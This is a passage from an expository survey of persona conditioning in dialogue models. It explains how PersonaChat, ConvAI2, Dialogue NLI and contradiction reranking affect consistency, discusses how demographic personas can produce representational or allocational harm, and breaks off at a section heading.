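# Persona conditioning in dialogue systems: its effect on consistency and on the treatment of demographic groups

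## What persona conditioning is, and what coherent and fair would mean

Persona conditioning shapes a dialogue model's replies by giving the model a short description of a speaker, called the persona, along with the conversation so far. A dialogue model is a program that produces the next turn in a conversation, and either its developer or its user can supply the persona. The persona may be five sentences of personal facts, such as "I am an artist" and "I have four children", or just a label like "a woman". It usually describes the character the model plays, but it can also describe the person the model is talking to. Researchers took up the idea in the mid-2010s to stop chatbots contradicting themselves. In today's large language models, persona conditioning is usually an instruction in the prompt to respond as, for example, a doctor or a senior engineer. *How Persona Conditioning Changes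 Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in this sense.

*A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) defines a persona as the character that an artificial agent "plays or performs" in conversation, including its background facts, language behavior and interaction style. Other authors call the same thing a "personality" or "profile", sometimes switching terms from one paragraph to the next. Sutcliffe (2024), in *A Survey of Personality, Persona, and Profile in Conversational Agents and Chatbots*, gives up on separating the terms. The format of a persona also varies. *Recent Trends in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (Chen, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) lists descriptive sentences, sets of attributes with values (gender, age, location), and user IDs that point to a person's past comments.

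### The fault that personas were to cure

Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, trained a neural network on about 62 million sentences of film subtitles. It said it was a lawyer when they asked what its job was, and a doctor when they asked what it did. It was consistent on another question, answering that it was a leader whether they asked if it was "a leader or a follower" or "a follower or a leader". Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, repeat the exchange about its job and remark that such contradictions are jarring even when they are fairly rare and each answer is plausible on its own.

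The network learned to predict each subtitle from the one just before it, and the files did not record who was speaking, so training did not discourage it from contradicting what a character had said ten lines earlier.

A little notation shows why the problem goes beyond film subtitles. Write C for the conversation so far and R for a reply. A dialogue model assigns each possible reply a probability, p(R | C), which it builds up word by word: the probability of the first word given C, times the probability of the second word given C and the first word, and so on to the end. Training raises the probability of the replies that people really gave. But many different people gave them. If s stands for a speaker in the training data, the model is fitting an average:

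p(R | C) = Σₛ p(s | C) · p(R | C, s)

A model trained on many speakers weights each speaker's way of answering by how likely that speaker is to be the one talking. Suppose, with invented figures, that 4 percent of the answers to "What is your job?" in the data come from lawyers and 3 percent from doctors, that the shares are reversed for "What do you do?", and that every other occupation is rarer. A model that always picks the likeliest reply will contradict itself, answering as a lawyer to one wording and a doctor to the other, even though both replies match its data. Li and colleagues describe the likeliest reply as in effect a "consensus response" of everyone in the training data. In their example, a network trained on Twitter conversations answers that it lives in Los Angeles, then in Madrid, then in England.

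A model that made full use of the history would escape the trap, because the answer "lawyer" ought to shift the weights p(s | C) towards lawyers for the rest of the conversation. Persona conditioning does not wait for that. It adds the persona, P, to what the model has in front of it from the start:

p(R | C, P) = Σₛ p(s | C, P) · p(R | C, s)

This picture is simplified, since a real network keeps no list of speakers, and it assumes that P carries no information about the reply beyond who is likely to be speaking. But it shows what to expect from a persona. With "I am a lawyer" in P, doctors contribute almost nothing to the sum, however the user words the question. The persona changes probabilities without making any reply impossible, so the model can still contradict it.

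The formula also suggests how a persona could bring in more than the facts written in it. A few sentences leave most subjects open, and on those the model falls back on speakers who fit the description. Li and colleagues designed their system to do this by representing each speaker as a list of numbers learned from that speaker's messages, so that people who talk alike have similar lists. If two speakers both sound British, and one has said that he lives in the UK, the model can give that answer for the other too, though nobody asked him. Guessing from similar speakers is sensible here, but when the persona is "I am a woman" or "I am a lower class person", it could introduce a stereotype.

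### What "coherent" can mean

Papers on dialogue often use "coherent" in different senses. In *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, Finch and Choi (2020) collected the definitions researchers had used when asking people to rate chatbots. "Coherence" meant relevance to the input in one paper and the fluency of the whole dialogue in another. In one case, "consistency" meant good grammar. *Assigning personality/identity to a chatting machine for coherent conversation generation* (2017) uses "coherent" to mean faithful to a preset identity.

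Coherence involves at least three properties. A reply is relevant if it is on topic given the last turn. A model is self-consistent if it does not contradict its own earlier statements, and persona-consistent if it does not contradict the persona supplied to it. A reply can easily satisfy one of these and violate another. Suppose the persona contains "I am a lawyer", but the model has already said it is a doctor, and the user asks again what it does. Either answer would be relevant, but "lawyer" would contradict the model's earlier statement and "doctor" would contradict the persona.

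| Reply | Relevant | Self-consistent | Persona-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm a doctor." | yes | yes | no |
| "I'm a lawyer." | yes | no | yes |
| "I went swimming yesterday." | no | yes | yes |

After the first mistake, no direct answer to the question meets all three criteria. The irrelevant remark contradicts nothing, and neither would any number of vague ones, so a high consistency score is of little use without also checking that the model still answers questions.

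Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, turn the two kinds of consistency into formulas. Let r₁ to r_T be the model's replies, and let J(x, y) be 1 if a judge (here another language model) finds y consistent with x, and 0 if not. Then:

persona consistency = (1/T) · Σₜ J(P, rₜ), for t from 1 to T

self-consistency = 1/(T−1) · Σₜ min J(rᵢ, rₜ) over all i < t, for t from 2 to T

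Because self-consistency uses the minimum, a reply fails if it contradicts any earlier reply. Suppose a model with a lawyer persona gives ten replies. It says it is a lawyer in the first, a doctor in the second and a lawyer again in the third, and the other seven contradict nothing. Only the second reply contradicts the persona, so the model scores 9 out of 10 for consistency with the persona. It scores 7 out of 9 for self-consistency, because the second reply contradicts the first and the third contradicts the second. Returning to the persona after a slip therefore lowers the self-consistency score by a further point without affecting the persona score.

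Measured consistency also depends on what the judge counts as a contradiction. A person can be both a lawyer and a doctor, so a strictly logical test would not treat those two claims as contradictory. Welleck and colleagues therefore count as contradictory any two statements that the same person would be unlikely to make, such as looking forward to a basketball game and disliking sporting events. This rule is reasonable for hobbies but riskier for a demographic persona (one that names membership of a social group), because a judge's sense of what a woman or a Muslim is unlikely to say may itself be a stereotype.

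### Where a demographic attribute can sit

In a conversation, a gender or race can belong to the character the model plays, the user, or someone they are talking about. In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) distinguish between speaking as, speaking to and speaking about someone of a given gender, arguing that each affects the text differently. Sheng, Arnold and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction for demographic groups in general in *Revealing Persona Biases in Dialogue Systems*.

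In the notation above, the character's attribute is part of the agent's persona, which Chen and colleagues write as P_A, and the user's attribute is part of the user persona, P_U. The attribute of a person under discussion appears in the conversation C and needs no persona. A model can have either persona, both or neither, and the task in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018), the PersonaChat paper, allows all four combinations. Work on large language models has mostly split between the two kinds of persona. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls it role-playing when the persona belongs to the model and personalization when it belongs to the user.

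Who is harmed depends on where the demographic group appears in the conversation. If a model with a White persona insults Asian people, it harms the people it mentions. It may also reflect badly on White people, since, as Sheng and colleagues point out, users may take the replies for the real opinions of the persona's group. If the model gives a worse answer because it has taken the user for a woman, it harms the user. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) call this last concern first-person fairness. They contrast it with third-person fairness, the focus of most earlier work, where a system ranks people who are not part of the exchange, such as job applicants.

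One conversation can raise questions of fairness both to the user and to someone the user writes about. In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, a user called Lakisha has a chatbot help her write a reference letter for Emily, who wants a job at Harvard. The quality of the help matters to Lakisha, the wording of the letter matters to Emily, and both may relate to how people see women in universities. A test that varies only Lakisha's name will miss an unfair description of Emily.

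### Two kinds of harm

A system can treat people differently without harming anyone, as when a chatbot addresses each user by name. Dinan and colleagues use "bias" in a purely statistical sense, for any regularity that lets a classifier tell texts about men from texts about women. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) ask researchers to spell out which behavior is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

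Most of the field distinguishes representational harm from allocational harm. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, stereotypes it, or fails to recognize that it exists. Allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs. The same reply can cause both. Eloundou and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gets the same question from Mary and from John and advises Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. The two answers repeat a stereotype whether or not anyone follows them, and Mary may also lose an opportunity if she acts on the advice. Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harm matters in its own right, and that researchers should not have to justify studying it by pointing to a later harm such as a lost job.

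Authors disagree about how to classify poorer service, such as less accurate answers for one group of users. Blodgett and colleagues put differences in performance under representational harm. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, treat quality of service as a separate category. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) does the same, and adds that poorer service may lead to both representational and allocational harm. Poorer service seems to fit better under allocational harm, since someone who gets worse answers has received less of something useful, but the label matters little as long as studies report the difference.

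More importantly, tests rarely observe harm directly. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, distinguish what a system does in producing a sentence from the sentence's effect in the world, and use "harm" only for the effect. On that view, an offensive reply processed only by a test script has harmed no one. Counting such replies measures a behavior that tends to cause harm, but the amount of harm depends on who reads the replies and how those readers take them.

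### The level of harm and the gap between groups

Suppose a developer measures how often a model gives safe replies to users from two groups, before and after changing the model. The figures are invented, and the average assumes the groups are equal in size.

| | Group A | Group B | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 60% | 65% | 10 points |
| After | 90% | 75% | 82.5% | 15 points |

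Both groups are better off, but the gap between them has widened by half. A report could accurately describe an improvement by giving only the average, or a setback by giving only the gap. Counting unsafe replies changes the comparison again. They fell from 30 to 10 percent for group A and from 40 to 25 percent for group B, so group B went from getting a third more of them than group A to getting two and a half times as many.

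The average also depends on each group's share of the users. If group B makes up a tenth of them, the overall rate rises from 69 to 88.5 percent, and group B's smaller gain barely affects it.

A small gap does not guarantee good treatment either. A change that took both groups to 50 percent would close the gap but leave everyone worse off. Sheng and colleagues' definition of persona bias has the same limitation. They consider a model fair when switching its demographic persona makes a negligible difference to the amount of harmful replies, so a model that was equally offensive under every persona would pass. The definition is sound for measuring a gap, but it needs a measure of the overall amount of harmful replies alongside it.

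Persona conditioning raises two questions. The first is whether, and by how much, it makes a model more consistent with its own earlier statements and with the persona. The second is whether a persona, either the character's or the user's, changes what the model says, how well it reasons and how it treats people in ways that follow demographic lines or stereotypes. Answering the second question means checking both whether harm rises or falls overall and whether it differs between groups.

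## How PersonaChat gave a model a persona, and what that gained

### From learned vectors to written sentences

Li and colleagues learned a vector, or list of numbers, for each speaker from about 25 million short Twitter exchanges by 74,003 users. They included only users with at least 60 exchanges over six months. Their network had an encoder, which read the incoming message, and a decoder, which wrote the reply one word at a time. The decoder received the speaker's vector at every word, and training adjusted the vector along with the rest of the network.

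To test consistency, Li and colleagues wrote 24 pairs of questions whose answers ought to agree, such as which country and which city the speaker lives in. Judges compared answers from a network with speaker vectors and the same kind of network without them. Leaving out ties, they preferred the network with speaker vectors in 56.7 percent of cases, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Clear preferences were rare, at 6.1 percent for the speaker vectors and 1.6 percent for the baseline. One simulated user lived in Jakarta but, when asked where it was from, answered "England, you?" Li and colleagues call their gains "not spectacular", but add that the baseline was hard to beat because a consensus answer is often safe, as "I'm not pregnant" is for most speakers.

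Zhang and colleagues wanted personas that people could read. With written sentences, a developer can describe a new character that was not in the training data. People can't tell from a learned vector what it will make the model say, or write one by hand for a new character, and learning one requires dozens of messages from the person it represents. Zhang and colleagues also wanted a model that would learn about the person it was talking to, which the speaker vectors did not address.

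### The dataset

Zhang and colleagues built PersonaChat in three steps, using paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. First, workers invented 1,155 characters and described each in at least five sentences of up to 15 words. The instructions gave one example, a vegetarian who likes swimming, and left each character's job, family and gender to the worker.

Other workers then reworded every persona. People who act out a description tend to reuse its words, so a model could find the right reply just by matching them. The new sentences had to avoid the original words. "My father worked for Ford" could become "My dad worked in the car industry", but "My dad was employed by Ford" was too close.

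Finally, pairs of workers chatted, each playing a randomly chosen character without seeing the other's persona. They were told to chat naturally and get to know each other, and the software rejected messages that copied the persona. In an early trial the workers talked too much about themselves, so Zhang and colleagues added an instruction to both ask and answer questions. The workers produced 10,907 dialogues with 162,064 utterances, or about 15 per dialogue. The researchers held back 100 personas for validation and another 100 for testing, so the tests use characters that the model did not see in training.

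Chen and colleagues call such data artificial because the workers play a role. A worker who has five facts to convey in six to eight turns has reason to bring them up quickly. That probably makes a persona more useful for predicting the next reply in PersonaChat than in ordinary conversation.

### Two ways to use the sentences

The simplest way to supply a persona is to prepend its sentences to the conversation and treat everything as one text. Zhang and colleagues did this with a sequence-to-sequence (Seq2Seq) network. Its encoder is an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and updates a vector as it goes. The decoder receives only the final vector, so it can use information from the persona only if that vector still contains it after the encoder has read the whole conversation.

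Their alternative, the profile memory network, stores each persona sentence separately and looks up the relevant ones. One version ranks existing replies instead of writing new ones. It works as follows:

1. It adds up the vectors of the words in the conversation to get a vector q, and represents each persona sentence by a vector pᵢ in the same way.
2. It computes the similarity between q and each pᵢ. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
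3. It turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1:

sᵢ = exp(sim(q, pᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(sim(q, pⱼ))

4. It adds the weighted persona sentences to the conversation:

q⁺ = q + Σᵢ sᵢ pᵢ

5. It scores each candidate reply c by sim(q⁺, c) and picks the highest.

This weighting is called attention. Suppose the user asks about pets and the persona has three sentences, "I am an artist", "I have four children" and "I recently got a cat". If their similarities to the conversation have the invented values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, the weights are about 0.24, 0.27 and 0.49. The sentence about the cat contributes about as much to q⁺ as the other two together, so replies that mention a cat move up the ranking. Training adjusts the word vectors so that the person's actual reply scores higher than randomly chosen ones.

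The generative version writes its own replies and repeats the lookup for every word. Let F be a table with one row for each persona sentence, hₜ the decoder's state at word t, and Wₐ a table of learned numbers. Then:

aₜ = softmax(F Wₐ hₜ) and cₜ = aₜᵀ F

Softmax is the operation in step 3, so aₜ holds the weights and cₜ is the weighted mix of persona sentences. The decoder takes this mix as part of its next input, so unlike Seq2Seq, it can still use the cat sentence at the end of a long reply.

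Zhang and colleagues also added a second lookup to the ranking network. The resulting key-value network first computes q⁺, then searches the training data for similar conversations and adds in the replies people gave there. It was their best ranking model, and they used it for the human ratings.

### What the automatic scores measured

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the words of a real reply. If w₁ to w_m are those words, and p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to each one after seeing everything before it, then:

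perplexity = exp(−(1/m) · Σᵢ log p(wᵢ))

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 40 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the correct words is 1 in 40.

Hits@1 measures how often the model ranks the real reply first among 20 candidates. The other 19 are random replies from other dialogues, so guessing would score 0.05. Generative models can also be scored this way, by ranking the candidates by the probability the model assigns to each.

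| Model and measure | No persona | Original persona | Reworded persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq, perplexity | 38.08 | 40.53 | 40.65 |
| Generative profile memory, perplexity | 38.08 | 34.54 | 38.21 |
| Word matching, hits@1 | 0.214 | 0.410 | 0.207 |
| Starspace, hits@1 | 0.318 | 0.491 | 0.322 |
| Ranking profile memory, hits@1 | 0.318 | 0.509 | 0.354 |
| Key-value profile memory, hits@1 | 0.349 | 0.511 | 0.351 |

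Prepending the persona made Seq2Seq worse at predicting replies, probably because it has to squeeze the persona and the whole conversation into one vector. Using attention over the persona made the generative model modestly better. Its perplexity fell from 38.08 to 34.54, which raises the average probability of the correct word from 2.6 to 2.9 percent.

Attention mattered less for ranking, where almost all of the gain came from having the persona. Starspace, a ranking model that pools the persona's words with those of the conversation, rose from 0.318 without a persona to 0.491 when trained on the reworded personas, nearly as far as the memory network. When both were trained on the original personas, Starspace scored slightly higher, at 0.481 against 0.473.

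Much of that gain depended on words that the personas shared with the dialogue. The ranking memory network gained 19 percentage points from the original personas but fewer than 4 from the reworded ones, and the generative network's perplexity was no better with a reworded persona than with none. Some of the loss may instead have come from rewrites that changed the meaning. Workers could replace "I like basketball" with a sentence about being a fan of Michael Jordan, which is a poorer clue to a reply about playing. But the simple word-matching system fell from 0.410 with the original personas to 0.207 with the reworded ones, slightly below its score with no persona, so the rewriting did remove easy word matches.

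Zhang and colleagues also gave the models the other speaker's persona. This lowered the ranking network's hits@1 from 0.318 to 0.299, but improved the generative network's perplexity to 36.42, about half the improvement from the model's own persona. They suspected that the partner's persona helped little because most speakers talked about themselves. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Partner Matters!*, found a small benefit with a stronger ranking model. Its hits@1 rose from 0.707 to 0.712 with the partner's persona and to 0.843 with its own.

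Neither measure tests consistency well. The wrong candidates in hits@1 come from other conversations, mostly between other characters, so a persona that mentions a cat helps the model pick the reply about a cat. The candidates rarely include a reply that is on topic but contradicts the persona, which is the mistake personas were supposed to prevent.

### What the human raters noticed

For a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues had workers chat with the models, without telling them that their partner was a machine. The workers then rated the partner's fluency, engagingness and consistency from 1 to 5. The instructions for consistency gave the example of "I have a dog" followed by "I have no pets", so the rating mainly concerns self-consistency. Finally, the workers saw two personas and guessed which one their partner had. Each model had 100 dialogues. Standard deviations are in brackets.

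| Partner | Consistency | Persona detection | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq, no persona | 2.98 (1.45) | 0.51 (0.50) | 3.18 (1.41) |
| Generative profile memory, with persona | 3.14 (1.26) | 0.72 (0.45) | 3.13 (1.39) |
| Key-value memory, no persona | 3.36 (1.37) | 0.59 (0.49) | 3.88 (0.98) |
| Key-value profile memory, with persona | 3.44 (1.30) | 0.81 (0.39) | 3.50 (1.17) |
| Human | 4.36 (0.92) | 0.95 (0.22) | 4.25 (1.06) |

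Consistency rose by 0.16 points in the generative model and 0.08 in the ranking model. The paper gives no significance test for these differences, but its table allows a rough calculation. If the ratings are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two generative models is:

√((1.45² + 1.26²) / 100) ≈ 0.19

The rise of 0.16 is therefore about 0.8 standard errors. The same calculation for the ranking models gives about 0.4. Differences this small would often occur by chance even if the persona had no effect, but they do not rule out an effect. For the generative model, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.5, and a rise of half a point would have been a worthwhile improvement.

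The calculation assumes that ratings are independent, which is a strong assumption. Kulikov and Miller (2018), in *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, collected ratings of PersonaChat conversations and found "huge variance", which they attributed to some workers rating generously and others harshly. The true uncertainty is larger than calculated if a few workers rated many of one model's dialogues, but it could be smaller if the same workers rated both models. Other rating methods might have detected a smaller effect, but Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five methods and found that none was best for every pair of models.

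The two changes in persona detection are much clearer, at roughly 3.1 and 3.5 standard errors. Workers could tell which character the model was playing. But a model can be recognizable and still contradict its persona. In one of the published chats, the key-value network has a persona that includes "I am a writer" and "I have two cats". Its first reply is that it does not have pets. Most of the conversation is then about its novel, which would make the persona easy to pick out.

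Some later rating scales combine reflecting the persona and not contradicting it into one score. *Score Before You Speak* (2025), which tests Meta's large language model Llama 3.1 on PersonaChat, has raters give a reply 1 for persona consistency if it contradicts the persona, 2 if it neither reflects nor contradicts it, and 3 if it reflects it. A model could raise its average score by mentioning its persona more often, even if it contradicted the persona just as much.

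Engagingness barely changed in the generative model and fell from 3.88 to 3.50 in the ranking model, a drop of about 2.5 standard errors. A side experiment may explain the drop. Zhang and colleagues tried to work out the human's persona from the ranking model's messages, which is possible only if the model responds to what the human says. The error rate was 11 percent when the model had no persona and 25 percent when it had one. They suggest that the model without a persona talked less about itself and responded more to its partner.

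The training data affected the ratings more than the persona did. A key-value network trained on film subtitles scored 2.06 for consistency, while the same kind of network trained on PersonaChat and given no persona scored 3.36. That 1.3-point gap is many times the effect of adding a persona. It may partly reflect general quality, since the subtitle model produced remarks such as "Dynamic structure can absorb shock", and a worker might well rate such a partner lower on every scale.

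The paper showed that written personas help a model predict what a person playing that character would say, and that people can recognize the character. It also concludes that annotators scored models with personas as more consistent, "although not more engaging". The averages do point that way, but the evidence for better consistency is weak, and the paper notes that the ratings' high variance obscures the differences. Later work has sometimes claimed more than the paper's ratings support. For example, *Training Millions of Personalized Dialogue Agents* (Mazaré, Humeau and colleagues, 2018) cites the paper as having shown that personas increase engagement.

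### ConvAI2 and the arrival of pretrained models

Automatic scores on PersonaChat soon rose sharply, largely because researchers began training models on much larger collections of text first. Mazaré and colleagues extracted about 5 million personas from Reddit, mostly by selecting users' sentences that contained "I" or "my". Their model was a transformer, a type of network that relies on attention throughout. Trained on PersonaChat alone, it reached a hits@1 of 0.421 with reworded personas, compared with 0.354 for Zhang and colleagues' model. Training on Reddit first raised the score to 0.607.

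They also ran a control that the PersonaChat experiments had lacked. On Reddit, where the model had to pick the right reply from 100 candidates, a persona made of the user's own sentences raised accuracy from 0.691 to 0.744. A persona made of random sentences from the whole dataset lowered it to 0.669. The gain therefore came from information about the speaker rather than from extra text alone.

In 2018 PersonaChat became the basis of a competition, ConvAI2, with a new hidden test set of 100 personas and 1,015 dialogues. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) reports that the company Hugging Face won on all the automatic measures. Its model had a perplexity of 16.28, against 29.8 for the organizers' Seq2Seq baseline with attention, and a hits@1 of 0.807, against 0.552 for the key-value network.

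Hugging Face had gone back to prepending the persona. *TransferTransfo* (Wolf, Sanh and colleagues, 2019) describes its system, a transformer pretrained on more than 7,000 unpublished books. The input was the persona followed by the last few utterances, with markers showing whether each word belonged to the persona or to one of the two speakers. Hugging Face then trained the model on PersonaChat to predict the next word and, at the same time, to tell the real next utterance from random ones. Because a transformer can attend directly to any earlier word, the persona did not have to be compressed into a single vector, as it had been in Seq2Seq.

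Attention probably accounts for only part of the improvement. In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues also prepended the persona to the input, but they used an LSTM whose decoder could attend to that input. Its perplexity on the public validation set was 26.83, compared with 17.51 for Hugging Face's transformer. The transformer's larger size and its training on books may explain much of the rest. Wolf and colleagues add that PersonaChat is unusually easy to predict in places, because many dialogues open with the same greetings and people borrow phrases from their personas.

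A model can get better at prediction without making better use of the persona. Gu and colleagues used BERT, another pretrained transformer, to rank replies, and their results help distinguish these two improvements.

| Hits@1 | No persona | Original persona | Reworded persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value network, 2018 | 0.349 | 0.511 | 0.351 |
| BERT, 2021 | 0.707 | 0.843 | 0.794 |

BERT scored higher without a persona than the 2018 network did with one. The original personas added 16 percentage points in 2018 and 14 in 2021, so most of the overall rise did not come from personas. The reworded personas added almost nothing in 2018 but nearly 9 points in 2021, which suggests that the pretrained model could connect a persona to a reply by meaning, even when the two shared few words.

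Lost in Conversation won the human evaluation at ConvAI2, although Hugging Face had the best automatic scores. Workers rated 100 conversations with each finalist for enjoyment, from 1 to 4, and guessed its persona as in the original study. Lost in Conversation scored 3.11 for enjoyment, Hugging Face 2.68, and humans 3.48. On persona detection, Hugging Face scored 0.98, higher than the 0.96 for humans. Another finalist scored 0.93 on detection but had the lowest enjoyment score, 1.6. Dinan and colleagues often saw models repeat their persona sentences almost word for word, which makes the persona easy to identify but the conversation dull.

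Hugging Face's model also asked too many questions. It began a reply with a question word 107 times in its 100 conversations, while humans did so 12 times. See and colleagues later matched the winner's raw enjoyment score of 3.1 by limiting repetition and adjusting how often their LSTM asked questions, though they had pretrained it on about a twelfth as much text. After testing 28 configurations, they concluded that repetition was by far the biggest problem with simple systems of this kind.

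The competition's third automatic measure, F1, counts how many words a reply shares with the real one. Dinan and colleagues found that answering every message with "i am you to do and your is like" would have scored a higher F1 than every entrant.

The judges in ConvAI2 were not asked about consistency, and the best models still contradicted themselves within a few turns. One said it was a snowboard instructor and then that it worked for a food company. Dinan and colleagues thought such contradictions had probably lowered the ratings. They pointed to a new task, dialogue natural language inference, as a way to count contradictions and train models to avoid them. In this task, a model labels pairs of utterances as agreeing, contradictory or neutral.

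## Detecting and training out contradictions of the persona

### Why a model contradicts a persona it can see

A persona-conditioned model has its persona in front of it whenever it replies, but standard training does little to stop it from contradicting what is there. For each real reply, with words y₁ to y_T, likelihood training minimizes this loss, where x is the persona and the conversation so far:

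L_MLE = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

When a model is trained by imitation, its loss depends only on the probabilities it gives to the words the person actually wrote. Suppose the persona includes "I have a cat", the user asks about pets, and the real reply starts with "Yes". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, the loss for that word is 0.51, whether the remaining 0.4 goes to "Sure" or to "No", which would contradict the persona. In *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Shea and Yu (2023) attribute the inconsistency of models trained only by imitation to this lack of a penalty for contradictions.

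Most training replies also have little to do with most of the persona. In *MoCoRP*, Lee, Choi and Lee (2025) used a classifier to compare the replies in ConvAI2's training data with each sentence of the speaker's persona. It labeled 84 percent of the pairs as neutral and only 14 percent as agreeing.

Contradictions can even look like good replies, because they often share the persona's wording. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, using a transformer fine-tuned for ConvAI2. The model's average perplexity was 12.5 for sentences that contradicted an earlier one and 36.7 for neutral sentences. When the two kinds were paired, the neutral sentence had the lower perplexity only 18 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. In one case, where the earlier sentence mentioned 12 years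 working in real estate, a near copy that changed "12" to "fifteen" had a lower perplexity than an accurate paraphrase.

Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Will I Sound Like Me?*, found that three of the best PersonaChat models ranked contradictory replies first more often than the real one. For a persona with blonde hair, one model gave "blonde" in the real reply a perplexity of 462 and "brown" in a contradictory reply 17. The contradicting words had an average perplexity of 106.7, compared with 280.1 for their counterparts in the real replies. Those averages come only from cases where the model ranked the contradiction higher, so they probably exaggerate the general difference.

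### Turning personal facts into labels

In natural language inference (NLI), the label for agreement is "entailment". Welleck and colleagues built Dialogue NLI, a dataset of labeled pairs of sentences from PersonaChat.

Their broad definition of inconsistency, mentioned earlier, covers logical contradictions and also "two utterances not likely to be said by the same persona". Likewise, an utterance contradicts a persona if someone with that persona would be unlikely to say it. The definition sets no threshold for "not likely", and almost any specific sentence is improbable, so in practice the labels depend on a set of rules.

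The rules operate on triples, which reduce a sentence to two things and the relation between them. "I have a pet dog" becomes (i, have_pet, dog). Paid workers chose a triple for each of 10,832 persona sentences from drop-down menus. Software then gave the same triple to an utterance if its speaker had that persona sentence and the utterance either contained the triple's last item, such as "dog", or closely resembled the sentence. Comparing triples gives the label:

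| Rule | Example of a pair | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Same triple | Playing in chess tournaments; liking chess | Entailment |
| One sentence has no triple | "How are you today?"; drinking espresso | Neutral |
| Two different facts from one persona | Loving Spain; planning to retire | Neutral |
| Relations that are independent | Having a car; having pets | Neutral |
| Relations that are opposed | Disliking cooking; liking cooking | Contradiction |
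| Same relation, incompatible value | Being short; being seven feet tall | Contradiction |
| Different number | Three sisters; four sisters | Contradiction |

This produced 310,110 training pairs, of which 100,000 are entailments, 100,000 are neutral and 110,110 are contradictions. Incompatible values account for 71 percent of the contradictions. Any two different values count as incompatible for some relations, including profession, nationality, gender and previous profession. The dataset therefore labels "I used to be a teacher" and "I used to be a nurse" as a contradiction, although many people have held both jobs.

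Welleck and colleagues had three people label each of the 16,500 test pairs and kept the 75 percent where at least two agreed with the rule-based label. Only 67 percent of the contradictions made by changing a value were kept, so the rules are least reliable for the most common kind of contradiction.

The definition also works poorly for unusual people. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) uses "persona incongruity" to describe a persona's true stance that has a low probability under the model's learned distribution. A judge that treats unlikely replies as inconsistent would mark an accurate reply expressing that stance as an error, which matters when the persona names a social group.

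### Reranking the replies

Welleck and colleagues trained a classifier on these pairs. It agreed with 92 percent of the labels that people had confirmed, compared with 47 percent for a similar classifier trained on image captions. They then used their classifier to rerank the replies of PersonaChat's key-value network, without changing the network.

The dialogue model gives each candidate reply i a score sᵢ. The classifier compares the reply with every persona sentence. If it finds no contradiction, the contradiction score cᵢ is 0. Otherwise, cᵢ is its confidence in the contradiction it is surest of. The new score is:

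sᵢ′ = sᵢ − λ (s₁ − s_k) cᵢ

Here s₁ is the highest original score, s_k is the k-th highest, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a top reply that certainly contradicts the persona drops to the score of the k-th reply. Suppose the persona says "I have two dogs", the user asks about pets, and k is 3. With invented scores, s₁ − s_k is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, and the calculation is:

| Candidate | Original score | Contradiction score | New score |
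|---|---|---|---|
| "No, I don't have any pets." | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.60 − 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.33 |
| "Yes, I have two dogs." | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "I love the weather today." | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

The reply about the dogs now ranks first. The penalty lowers the contradiction's score but doesn't exclude it, so if the reply about the dogs had not been among the candidates, the contradiction would still have ranked above the remark about the weather.

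Each test dialogue had 31 candidate replies: the real one, ten others with the same triple, ten contradictions and ten random utterances. The table gives the percentage of dialogues in which each kind of reply ranked first, with λ = 1 and k = 10.

| Subject of the persona fact | Contradiction, before | Contradiction, after | Real reply, before | Real reply, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possessions | 32.5 | 8.96 | 30.2 | 37.3 |
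| Likes | 17.6 | 4.1 | 16.9 | 18.7 |
| Attributes | 8.0 | 5.7 | 35.2 | 36.4 |

These reductions are large for possessions and likes, but the test sets were designed to provoke contradictions. A third of the candidates contradicted the persona, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a chatbot does so in ordinary conversation. The same rules were also used to label the classifier's training data and to identify contradictions among the candidates, which favors the classifier.

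People who chatted with the two versions saw a smaller improvement. In 100 conversations per version, they marked each utterance that contradicted the persona or an earlier utterance. After an adjustment for strict and lenient raters, the estimated contradiction rate fell from 25 to 16 percent. The standard deviations of the two estimates are 8 and 6 points, so if the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is about 10 points, slightly more than the 9-point difference.

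### Moving the signal into training

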